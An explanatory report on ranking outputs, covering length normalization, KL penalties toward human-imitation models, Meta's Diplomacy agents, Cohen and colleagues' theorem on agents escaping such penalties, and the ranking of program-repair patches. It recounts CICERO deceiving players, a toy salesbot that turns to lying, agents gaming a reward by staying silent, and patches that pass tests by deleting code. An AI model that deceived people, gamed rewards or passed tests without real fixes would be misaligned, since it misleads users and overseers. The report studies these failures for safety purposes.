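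### Dividing by length

Anyone who ranks outputs such as translations or software patches by likelihood has to decide whether to adjust for length. The usual adjustment, *length normalization*, divides an output's log-probability by its number of tokens. Yoshida and colleagues' results for the Thai headline show how much this can change the ranking (the token counts include the end marker).

| Translation | Tokens | Log-probability | Per token |
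|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | −7.91 | −7.9 |
| Four people died | 4 | −9.22 | −2.3 |
| A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 10 | −10.63 | −1.1 |
| The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 12 | −9.60 | −0.8 |

The empty translation has the highest total, with a probability of only about 0.04%, but by far the lowest average. Stahlberg and Byrne found exact search practical for roughly half of their sentences. On those, normalization raised exact search's BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4, just below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

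Talwar and colleagues compared the two rankings on MATH-500 by taking the most probable of several answers from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Ranking by total log-probability gave 62.6% accuracy, no better than a single answer with sharpened tokens, while ranking by average log-probability gave 67.2%.

Ranking outputs by their average log-probability per token can also favor bad outputs. If a phrase becomes more predictable each time it appears, a long loop of repetitions can have an average close to zero, the highest possible value. Yoshida and colleagues point out that this normalization also fails to exclude a "translation" that copies the original sentence, since the copy is about as long as a real translation.

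The same difficulty arises when a model picks from a list. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models sorting texts into categories choose short labels such as "Sports" too often, and that averaging over tokens does not fully correct this. In product recommendation, *LBR* (2026) reports that normalization can favor items with long names and make recommendations less accurate. Long names often contain tokens that are almost certain once the name has begun, and these raise the average without making the item a better match.

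## Staying close to a model of human behaviour

Likelihood measures how ordinary a plan is but not how well it works, so many designers combine it with a score for effectiveness. They first train a model to predict what people would do, which is known as *imitation learning*. They then have a system optimise the score, with a penalty for departing from the model's predictions.

### What the penalty does

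Suppose the human model takes action a with probability τ(a), and a computer estimates the action's value as Q(a). The system looks for probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence from the human model, and λ is the price of each nat. Let P*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Collecting the logarithms turns the expression into

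λ · log Z − λ · D(π‖P*)

Only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is P* itself:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

This is a soft choice with the human model as the base distribution and λ as the temperature.

For example, a system that answers customers' questions about a product can answer plainly, exaggerate or lie. Human salespeople do these 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the time, and the expected sales are worth 1, 2 and 4 respectively.

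| | Answers plainly | Exaggerates | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| λ = 10 | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |
| λ = 1 | 76% | 23% | 1.7% |
| λ = 0.5 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.5% | 3% | 96% |

With a large λ the system copies people, and with a small one it maximizes sales. The change is abrupt. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.25 raises the share of lies from 1.7% to 96%. Even then, the divergence from the human model is only about 6.6 nats, and it would be only 6.9 if the system lied every time.

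### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Games provided good early evidence for this kind of penalty. Programs that learn chess or Go by playing themselves beat all human players but make moves that people find hard to understand. Training a program only to imitate people makes it good at predicting human moves, but it tends to play worse than the strong players it imitates.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added a search to the imitators that looked ahead through possible continuations. A setting controlled how strongly the imitator's predictions influenced the result. The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the move a person had made.

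| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

With a suitable setting, the program predicted people's moves better than the imitator did and won more than 85% of its games against it. In chess, its predictions improved most for the strongest players, plausibly because they look ahead too. When the pull was too weak, the program's moves became less human.

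In the board game Diplomacy, unlike in chess, players need their opponents to understand them. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write down their moves in secret. They need allies to do well. In "no-press" games they cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

Jacob and colleagues tried several values of λ in no-press Diplomacy. At λ = 0.1, their program predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and also predicted human moves better. A mild penalty improved play because a program that ignores human conventions is worse at predicting what its neighbours will do.

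*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament between 62 people and several agents, including two versions of one called Diplodocus. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six humans, so an average player would score about 14%. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among players with at least five games. An agent that had learned entirely from self-play averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. But three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

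Diplodocus used λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 to predict the other players. For its own moves it used 0.0001, except on the first turn. At that setting, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score makes a move roughly 22,000 times as likely, so the penalty did little to restrain the agent's own choice. Its moves stayed recognizable mostly because of its training, which used stronger penalties, and a shortlist of at most 30 likely moves per player.

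### CICERO talks to its opponents

Meta's next agent, CICERO, played the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports its results in 40 online games against 82 people, who did not know they were playing an AI system. CICERO's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

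Pure imitation would have made CICERO easy to deceive. Meta (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad CICERO agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In the training data, players wrote such messages only after a real agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even if this were a blunder. CICERO therefore starts from an imitator's predictions and adjusts them towards higher-value moves, with the penalty keeping the adjustments small.

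For its own move, CICERO takes the single action with the highest total of

value + 0.003 · log τ(a)

This is the kind of rule Carey warned about, because it adds the logarithm of the base probability to the score and then picks the option with the highest total. If nine players in ten would keep a promise and one in ten would break it, CICERO breaks it once doing so adds 0.0066 to the value. If value means a share of the final score, that is about two thirds of a percentage point. For a betrayal that only one player in a thousand would commit, the threshold is about two percentage points.

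A language model trained on human games writes CICERO's messages. CICERO gives it an *intent*, a set of moves for CICERO and for the player receiving the message. CICERO's part of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. For the other player's part, it filters out moves that the player is unlikely to make, then picks the remaining move with the highest value for CICERO.

Several filters then check each message:

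- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. In a test on 362 messages they caught 83% of it.
- Another filter rejects messages that make the intended moves less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages it caught 65% of the bad ones, and it rejected 24% of all messages.
- A third rejects messages that would lower the value of CICERO's planned move. Experts preferred the accepted message to the rejected one 62% of the time.

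The third filter exists because an honest agent may reveal its plans to the player it is about to attack. The filter should reject such honest warnings, so it is poorly suited to keeping the agent honest.

### Did CICERO lie?

In the CICERO paper, Bakhtin and colleagues describe the agent as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." To train the model that labels messages with intents, they had used only games in which the players seemed truthful. Park and colleagues examined the game transcripts in their survey *AI Deception* (2023) and reached a very different conclusion.

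In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

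CICERO's makers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that it doesn't always do what it has discussed, because it may revise its plans, but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn* reports that when Agence France-Presse later asked about the survey, Meta did not contest the deceptions and called CICERO "purely a research project".

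The defence is possible in a narrow sense because CICERO recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so each message to England could have matched the plan at that moment. The online essay *we need to talk about cicero* considers this reading of the North Sea conversation and finds it technically possible but absurd as an account of deception. Either way, England was exposed to a German attack, and a check on each message separately cannot catch a deception that takes three messages. The girlfriend excuse is a simpler case, because it describes no move that a check could compare with the plan. A model trained on human chat presumably learned that people who disappear from a game say things like this.

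CICERO may still have been more reliable than the people it played. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which the human players knew that some opponents were CICERO. The researchers used a program to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| CICERO to a human | 0.8% |
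| Human to CICERO | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 1.5% |

About half of the program's detections were false alarms, and it missed both false offers of alliance and excuses. The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people.

A penalty for unusual behaviour can't be expected to prevent betrayal in a game where people betray each other. It penalizes only actions that people rarely take, so the system can keep every common human fault and use it whenever that is to its advantage. To remove a fault, the designers have to remove it from the human model or add a filter that recognizes it. CICERO's designers tried some of both.

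### The gap between people and a model of them

A KL penalty measured from real human behaviour would rule out any action that no trusted person would ever take, because the divergence would be infinite. But the designer has only a learned model of that behaviour, which cannot be certain about situations missing from its data.

Suppose a human administrator never deletes the backups, and an imitator with limited data gives deletion a probability of 0.5%. The imitator is very accurate by the usual standard, because the divergence of the human from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. An agent penalised for diverging from the imitator can delete the backups 0.5% of the time without penalty, and if it is allowed 5.3 nats of divergence, it can delete them every time. A quantilizer has the same weakness, because it limits harm to 1/q times the imitator's rate, not the human's.

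*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how an agent might exploit this gap. At the time, developers trained the leading chatbots by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for diverging from an imitator, usually a language model trained only to predict text.

The ideal imitator, ξ, is based on *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method that considers every computable way of predicting the data. A predictor with an n-bit program gets the usual starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and that weight falls when it predicts badly. ξ averages all the predictions using these weights. It first watches trusted people act, then predicts what they would do next.

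Suppose an event E happens that has never happened before. Let h be the history so far, let U be the agent's score for a whole history, between 0 and 1, and let V* be the highest expected score still available according to the imitator's predictions. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that for any target v below V*, some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

D(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))] / log 2

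K is the length of the shortest description, as in the discussion of short plans, and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history. The constant d covers the code for a search and some bookkeeping. With logarithms to base 2, log 2 equals 1, so the limit is the sum of the four lengths in bits. This limit applies to the rest of the agent's life, however long that is.

After a new and easily described event, an agent can get nearly the highest possible score with a fixed total KL divergence from the model of human behaviour. The size of that divergence doesn't depend on how decent the humans in the data were.

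### How the proof works

Any predictor that fits the human data has a modified version that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts actions that score above v. The modified version needs a limited number of extra bits, because a short program can search for high-scoring actions without listing them.

If the addition takes 20 bits, the modified predictor starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two have made identical predictions because E has never happened, so no amount of human data can have changed the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the imitator therefore puts at least a millionth of its probability on high-scoring actions that perhaps no human has ever taken.

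The agent now takes those actions. Because the modified predictors predicted them correctly, the imitator, which keeps learning, gives those predictors more and more weight. Each further action of the same kind therefore adds a smaller penalty, and the total never exceeds 20 bits. Most of the penalty comes from switching to the new behaviour, and continuing it adds almost nothing.

Other odd behaviour gets some probability too, but behaviour with a short description gets the most. Maximizing a score has a shorter description than being as tactful as these people were, especially if the score is just the sum of the agent's rewards.

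### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of human data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because more simple events have already occurred in it, which increases K(E), the description length of the simplest event that has not yet occurred.

This takes an extremely long time. An agent that has watched a trillion steps has not yet seen step number 10\*\*13, which takes six characters to write. The latest step that a program of a given length can define grows faster than any computable function of that length. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the amount of data or the logarithm of that logarithm.

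Limiting *total variation distance* instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Total variation distance is, roughly, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. If the limit is 1%, an agent could give a 1% probability to something that no human would ever do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the score become more likely, even if the imitation of humans is perfect.

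### What the theorem assumes

No real system performs Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argue that problems with it should worry people building better and better predictors. A real neural network might assign strange behaviour a much lower or much higher probability than the ideal imitator does.

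The theorem also doesn't prove that a near-maximal score is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from earlier work and say it would hold if an agent could permanently secure the highest reward only by taking control of the reward from people, and was clever enough to find a way to do so. If an agent could get a nearly perfect score just by serving people well, the theorem would be no cause for concern.

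The bound is about 1,660 nats, since 300 characters of code at eight bits each come to 2,400 bits. A chatbot that may depart from its imitator by only 10 nats in a conversation is far below that, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to maximize its reward. But an agent that works for months could reach the bound, since at 0.01 nats per token it would take only 166,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

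### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the imitator. A small program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

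At first they used a fixed penalty per nat, as developers usually do, but had trouble setting it. Once an agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty had little effect, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. So they switched to a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Empty messages take up very little space, so an agent could collect many of these rewards in one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, and each empty message after that used very little. It also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing, and the agent kept the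 conversation silent less reliably.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agents' behaviour had moved further from that of real people than from the imitator's. In longer episodes, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the budget per token was smaller.

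Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

This supports the part of the argument about switching to a simple behaviour while staying close to the base model. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that reward-seeking is favoured for being simple, because silence would be simple whether or not anyone rewarded it. Silence may also have required an unusually small departure from the base model, Mixtral. The translation models discussed earlier often ranked an empty output first, and a similar bias in Mixtral would have helped these agents stay close to it while silent.

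### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to measure the penalty from a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible predictors and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns:

ν(a) = min over the plausible predictors of their probability for a

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a human what to do.

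| | Restart the server | Wait | Delete the backups | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Predictor 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Predictor 3 | 70% | 0% | 30% | |
| Cautious imitator | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

An ordinary average of the three would give deletion a probability of 10%. The cautious imitator gives it zero, so no agent with a finite KL budget can ever choose deletion.

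If the plausible set includes a correct model of the human, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human. The imitator drops a predictor from the set when that predictor's weight falls below α times the combined weight of the predictor and all those ranked above it. To keep the correct model in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer sets α below δ times that model's starting weight.

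The drawback is how often the agent has to ask. Over an unlimited time, the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so requests eventually become rare. But the probability at step t can fall as slowly as 1/t^0.4, which means about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The threshold can also be extremely small. If the shortest program that predicts a particular person is a million bits long, its starting weight is 2^(−1,000,000), and the imitator has to keep every rival predictor unless it is far less plausible than that. The set then contains so many predictors that some of them will disagree about almost anything.

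Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models separately might be a start, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also expect an agent limited in this way to perform worse than the best a superhuman system could do.

Even a perfect version would exclude only what the demonstrators never do. Trained on Diplomacy players, it would still leave room for broken promises.

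## Software repair: three ways to rank patches that pass the tests

An automatic repair tool generates many possible changes to a faulty program, called *patches*, and keeps those that pass the program's tests. The tests are the filter, and the tool still has to choose among the patches that pass. Researchers have tried breaking the tie by simplicity, resemblance to human work and language-model likelihood. They can check the results against programmers' own fixes, which already exist for most of the bugs studied.

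### A bug with two passing patches

The code below is meant to report whether a letter occurs in a text. It is adapted from an example in *DirectFix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2015).

```
for (i = 0; i < last; i++)
    if (text[i] == letter) return TRUE;
return FALSE;
```

The code numbers the characters from 0, and `last` is the final character's number. The loop runs only while `i` is less than `last`, so it never reaches the final character.

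Suppose three tests check that the program finds "?" in "ab?", "?" in "ab?c" and "!" in "!ab". The first test fails. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes the bug, and all three tests then pass.

The tests also pass if a tool deletes `if (text[i] == letter)`. The program then returns TRUE as soon as it enters the loop, whatever letter the user asked for, and TRUE is the right answer in every test. A fourth test that searched for "z" in "ab?" would have rejected this patch.

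### Most passing patches were wrong

The developers of GenProg, an early repair tool, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked its 414 patches. Only 110 really passed the tests, partly because some test scripts had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Of those 110, 104 did no more than delete a piece of code or make the program leave a function early. GenProg had correct patches for 2 of the 105 bugs. (Another 36 of the 105 turned out to be deliberate changes, so later studies use the remaining 69.)

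Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, and deleting the feature made that test pass. One such patch removed a safety check from libtiff, an image library, and reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Another left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress ordinary files.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed its wrong patches. It found new wrong patches for two bugs. After they added tests against those too, it found no patches, so the better tests ruled out wrong patches but didn't help the search reach correct ones.

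Later tools searched a richer set of patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two of these tools, SPR and Prophet, on the 69 bugs. For nine bugs in programs other than the PHP interpreter, Prophet's standard search found 2,564 passing patches, of which 7 were correct. For 13 bugs in PHP, it found 285, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any of the other programs has.

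They also let the tools change more parts of each program in more ways. Both tools rank the candidate patches, test them in that order and normally keep the first that passes. The table covers bugs for which Prophet's search included a correct patch.

| Prophet's search | Bugs with a correct patch in the search | First passing patch is correct | A wrong patch passes first | Nothing passes within 12 hours |
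|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The larger search included correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet's first passing patch was correct for nine fewer. Some of the loss came from running out of time, and the rest from wrong patches that passed the tests before Prophet reached the correct one. Giving a planner more options can likewise make its choices worse, unless the filter or the ranking also improves.

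### The smallest change

DirectFix, by Mechtaev and colleagues, looks for the passing patch that changes the program least. It translates the program into a logical formula, treated as a circuit that connects variables, constants and operators. A solver then looks for a solution that satisfies all the tests (the hard constraints) and breaks as few of the existing connections (the soft constraints) as possible. In this report's terms, the tests are a filter, and picking the smallest change is an extreme choice.

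Mechtaev and colleagues compared it with SemFix, a similar tool that has no preference for small changes. Both tools repaired 44 of the same bugs, using at most 50 tests per bug in most cases. The researchers then ran a much larger set of tests to find which repairs gave wrong outputs on other inputs.

| | DirectFix | SemFix |
|---|---|---|
| Repair equivalent to the programmer's | 53% | 17% |
| Repair changes the same line as the programmer's | 95% | 46% |
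| Repair gives a wrong output on the larger set of tests | 31% | 54% |
| Average number of symbols removed or added | 2.3 | 6.4 |

This is good evidence for preferring small changes when the bug is small. About two thirds of the 44 bugs were in versions of one 135-line program for air-traffic control, and many needed only a different operator or constant. The tools also differ in that SemFix decides where to make a repair before looking for one and can change only one line, while DirectFix considers the whole program at once.

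Preferring simple patches gave much worse results when tools could delete code. Other researchers had wondered why GenProg found simple patches for bugs that people had fixed with complicated ones. Qi and colleagues answered that the simple patches were wrong and that the bugs required complicated ones. DirectFix replaces expressions inside statements, so it has fewer ways to remove a whole feature in one small step. SPR had more ways to do this, and *Angelix* reports that SPR still deleted functionality in many of its passing repairs.

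As with the shortest program, the result depends on how the designer measures size. DirectFix counts the expressions a repair replaces. In the letter-search example, the correct repair replaces one expression, `i < last`. Replacing `text[i] == letter` with TRUE, which has the same effect as deleting the comparison, also changes one expression, so the two patches tie if the tool may use TRUE as a constant. Counting symbols instead favors the correct repair, which removes one symbol and adds one, while the other patch removes five and adds one. The difference would be smaller if the programmer had written the comparison as a single function call.

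### Resemblance to human patches

SPR ranks patches by hand-written rules. For example, it first tries changes to the condition of an existing `if` statement. Its successor, Prophet, searches the same patches but learns how to rank them from repairs people have made. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, collected 777 such repairs from eight open-source projects. When they tested Prophet on a program from one of those projects, they left that project's repairs out of the training data.

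Prophet gives each patch a probability of being correct:

P(patch) ∝ (1 − β)^r · exp(θ · φ)

Here r is the changed statement's rank on a list of possible bug locations, where statements that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones come first. The constant β sets how quickly the probability falls further down the list. The features φ are yes-or-no facts about the patch, and the weights θ measure how strongly each fact is associated with human repairs. Some features describe the kind of edit, such as adding an `if` in front of a function call. Others describe how the patch uses a value that already has a role in the surrounding code.

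In one PHP bug, checking whether a certain character of a string existed could trigger a needless error message. The correct patch skips the message. Another patch makes the function exit before it stores a result, but still passes because the test that exposes the bug doesn't check the result. Prophet ranked this patch lower because people rarely insert an early exit before code that still has to store something.

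Long and Rinard compared several ways of ordering the same patches for the 19 bugs with a correct patch in the standard search.

| Order of testing | First passing patch is correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 7 |
| Most suspicious statement first | 8 |
| Prophet, using only the kind of edit | 10 |
| SPR's hand-written rules | 11 |
| Prophet, using only the roles of values | 13 |
| Prophet | 15 |

For five of the 19 bugs, every passing patch was correct, so the order mattered only if the tool ran out of time. For the other 14, Prophet's first passing patch was correct 10 times and SPR's 6 times. Using the right values in the right places helped more than making the same kinds of edits as people.

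Picking the patches that Prophet ranked highest clearly beat picking at random. The wrong patches that passed the tests mostly ranked below the correct ones, as in the earlier example where false passes tend to score lower than sound plans. The advantage also depended on how strong the tests were. Long and Rinard calculated what would happen if a programmer reviewed up to ten passing patches per bug. Outside PHP, Prophet's order would lead to correct patches for 5 bugs, against an average of 2.1 for a random order. In PHP, where the tests were much stronger, Prophet's order would lead to 11 and a random order to 10.4. In the largest search, the larger pool of patches made both orders less successful, but Prophet's order still beat a random one overall, by 8 bugs to 4.5.

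Prophet also failed in one case because it imitates human repairs, few of which only remove code. One of the deliberate changes in the original set of 105 removed support for dates with two-digit years, so the right patch was a deletion. Kali, GenProg and another early tool all found it. Prophet could have made the same patch but ranked it low.

Prophet also learned from better examples than CICERO, which learned Diplomacy from people who sometimes broke promises. Prophet's examples were all bug fixes that developers had written and added to their projects. Choosing the option that most resembles what people do is safer when someone has already removed the behaviour that nobody should copy.

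### The least surprising code

Language models offer another way to judge whether code looks normal. Ray and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, found that fixing buggy code tends to make it more predictable to a language model. This suggests preferring the passing patch to which the model assigns the highest probability.

In *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022) tested this with nine models, which wrote up to 200 patches per bug in each setting. They measured how surprising a patch was by its average negative log-probability per token, which they call *mean entropy*. For one-line patches by Codex, an OpenAI model for code, the average was 0.57 for patches that failed the tests, 0.28 for patches that passed and 0.19 for correct ones. For GPT-NeoX, an open model, the figures were 0.71, 0.42 and 0.39. Across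 two sets of bugs and 16 combinations of model and task, correct patches were less surprising on average than passing ones in 26 of 32 comparisons, equally surprising in 3, and more surprising in 3.

In both examples, the gap between failing and passing patches is much larger than the gap between passing and correct ones. Likelihood is therefore most useful for deciding which patches to test first, since running tests takes time, and less useful for choosing among those that pass. Xia and colleagues found correct patches sooner by testing the least surprising ones first than by testing in random order.

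They also compared average surprise with total surprise, and the total worked slightly better. The total favours short outputs, as it did in translation, so it may have worked better partly because it prefers simpler patches. In translation that preference can lead to an empty output, but an empty patch usually fails the tests.

*Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Kolak and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much less surprising a patch is than the code it replaces. If the old line scores 1.0 and the new one 0.5, the patch gets +0.5. This measure makes some allowance for code that is unusual for good reasons, because it compares the patch with the line it replaces.

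They ranked 1,290 passing patches for 197 bugs in Java programs, with one correct patch per bug. The correct patch came first for 127 bugs, compared with 85 for Shibboleth, an earlier ranking tool that uses the similarity between the patch and the original code, among other things. Ranking by how suspicious the changed line was put the correct patch first for 36 bugs. A random pick would have been right for at least 33 on average, depending on how the patches were spread across the bugs.

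The top patch was still wrong for 70 bugs. Yang and colleagues explain that a model may rank a subtly wrong solution in several readable lines above a correct but hard-to-read single line, because each token of the wrong one is easier to predict. They also tried the measure as a filter on another 2,147 passing patches, accepting only those that reduced surprise. The filter kept 76% of the correct patches and rejected 62% of the wrong ones.

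A model may also assign a correct patch a high likelihood because it was trained on the repaired program. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to fix one of the bugs, it named the change in which the programmer had made the repair. Their rankings used older models, but those were also trained on public code. Xia and colleagues checked for this problem where they could access the training data. Of 128 successful repairs, 48 matched the programmer's patch and no other, and 20 of these also appeared in the training data. Most of the successes were therefore not simple copying, but memorization could still account for some of likelihood's advantage over other rankings.

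### Which tie-breaker works best?

The headline results of the three approaches look easy to compare, but they come from very different tests.

| Tie-breaker | Bugs | Chosen patch is correct | Alternatives on the same bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (DirectFix) | 44, mostly in small C programs | 53% | 17% (SemFix) |
| Resemblance to human patches (Prophet) | 19, in large C programs | 79% | 58% (SPR), 37% (random order) |
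| Largest drop in surprise (Yang and colleagues) | 197, in Java programs | 64% | 43% (Shibboleth) |

The figures are comparable only within a row because the methods chose from different sets of patches. Prophet often had hundreds of passing patches to choose from, while Yang and colleagues had between six and seven per bug on average. Their set always included a correct patch, which DirectFix's was not guaranteed to do. All three methods take the top-ranked patch, so the results don't show whether following the ranking less strictly would have done better.

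Studies that test several methods on the same patches are more informative, but their findings about simplicity conflict. In *Automated Patch Correctness Assessment*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2020) used 902 patches from 21 repair tools. They found that code features, such as how much a patch differs from the original, were generally effective at separating correct patches from wrong ones that passed the tests.

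*A Large-Scale Empirical Review of Patch Correctness Checking Approaches* repeated this kind of comparison on a new collection of patches and found that correct patches were no longer closer to the buggy code than wrong ones. *Attention* (2022), an earlier version of the study, lists the closeness measures it tested, which came from three repair tools. Language-model likelihood did substantially better than these measures. Programs trained to recognize correct patches, the study's closest equivalent to Prophet, tended to do well only on patches like their training examples. Methods that run the patched program and examine its behaviour remained effective overall, but much less so on complicated changes.

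On this evidence, likelihood is the best of the simple rankings for the bugs in these collections, but I would put more weight on the reversal in the results for simplicity. Whether a small change is a good sign depends on what kinds of wrong patches the tools produce, and that changed between collections. A designer therefore can't assume that a tie-breaker that worked with one planner will work with another.

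A narrower search can reduce the need for a tie-breaker. ClearView, an older tool for fixing security holes, observes a program in normal use and learns rules that always hold, such as the range of a variable. When an attack breaks a rule, ClearView generates patches that restore it, so most of the patches it can generate at least address the right problem. In one evaluation, it protected the Firefox browser against 9 of 10 attacks and, according to Long and Rinard, never had to try more than three patches for any one fault.

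### Patches that pass today

Language models now write whole patches, so tools no longer have to try thousands of mechanical edits. In Xia and colleagues' experiments on one set of Java bugs, the smallest model rewrote functions and found passing patches for 17 bugs, but correct ones for only 2. Codex found passing patches for 93 and correct ones for 49. A better model leaves the tie-breaker proportionally fewer bad patches to avoid.

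Current AI agents still produce many patches that pass the tests but aren't good enough to use. Developers often measure agents on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software problems mentioned earlier, where a problem counts as solved if the patch passes the project's tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.)

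Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, adds that the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. To account for the maintainers' inconsistency, the researchers also had them judge human-written patches.

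Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected because they were badly written. METR also notes that the agents had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as a human programmer would. Half therefore overestimates the share of passing patches that are false passes, but it is still a good reason to read patches before accepting them.

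*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identifies one cause. The benchmark runs only the test files that the programmer changed in the original repair, so a patch can break something else and still count as a solution. The study also presents PatchDiff, a program that writes new tests to find where an agent's patch behaves differently from the programmer's. A difference gives a reviewer something specific to check, but it doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong, since the problem description may allow both behaviours.

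The tests also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check their own solution, so the tests may require details that are missing from the problem description. A tie-breaker cannot recover a good patch that the tests have rejected.

When a system generates several patches for a problem, it can run the available tests on each and then use another language model to judge which is most likely to be right. Iyengar used such a judge on SWE-bench problems. Unlike a likelihood score, this judge can take into account the problem description and what the patch does. But if the benchmark's tests determine which patches count as correct, the experiment can't show whether the judge picks patches that a maintainer would accept.

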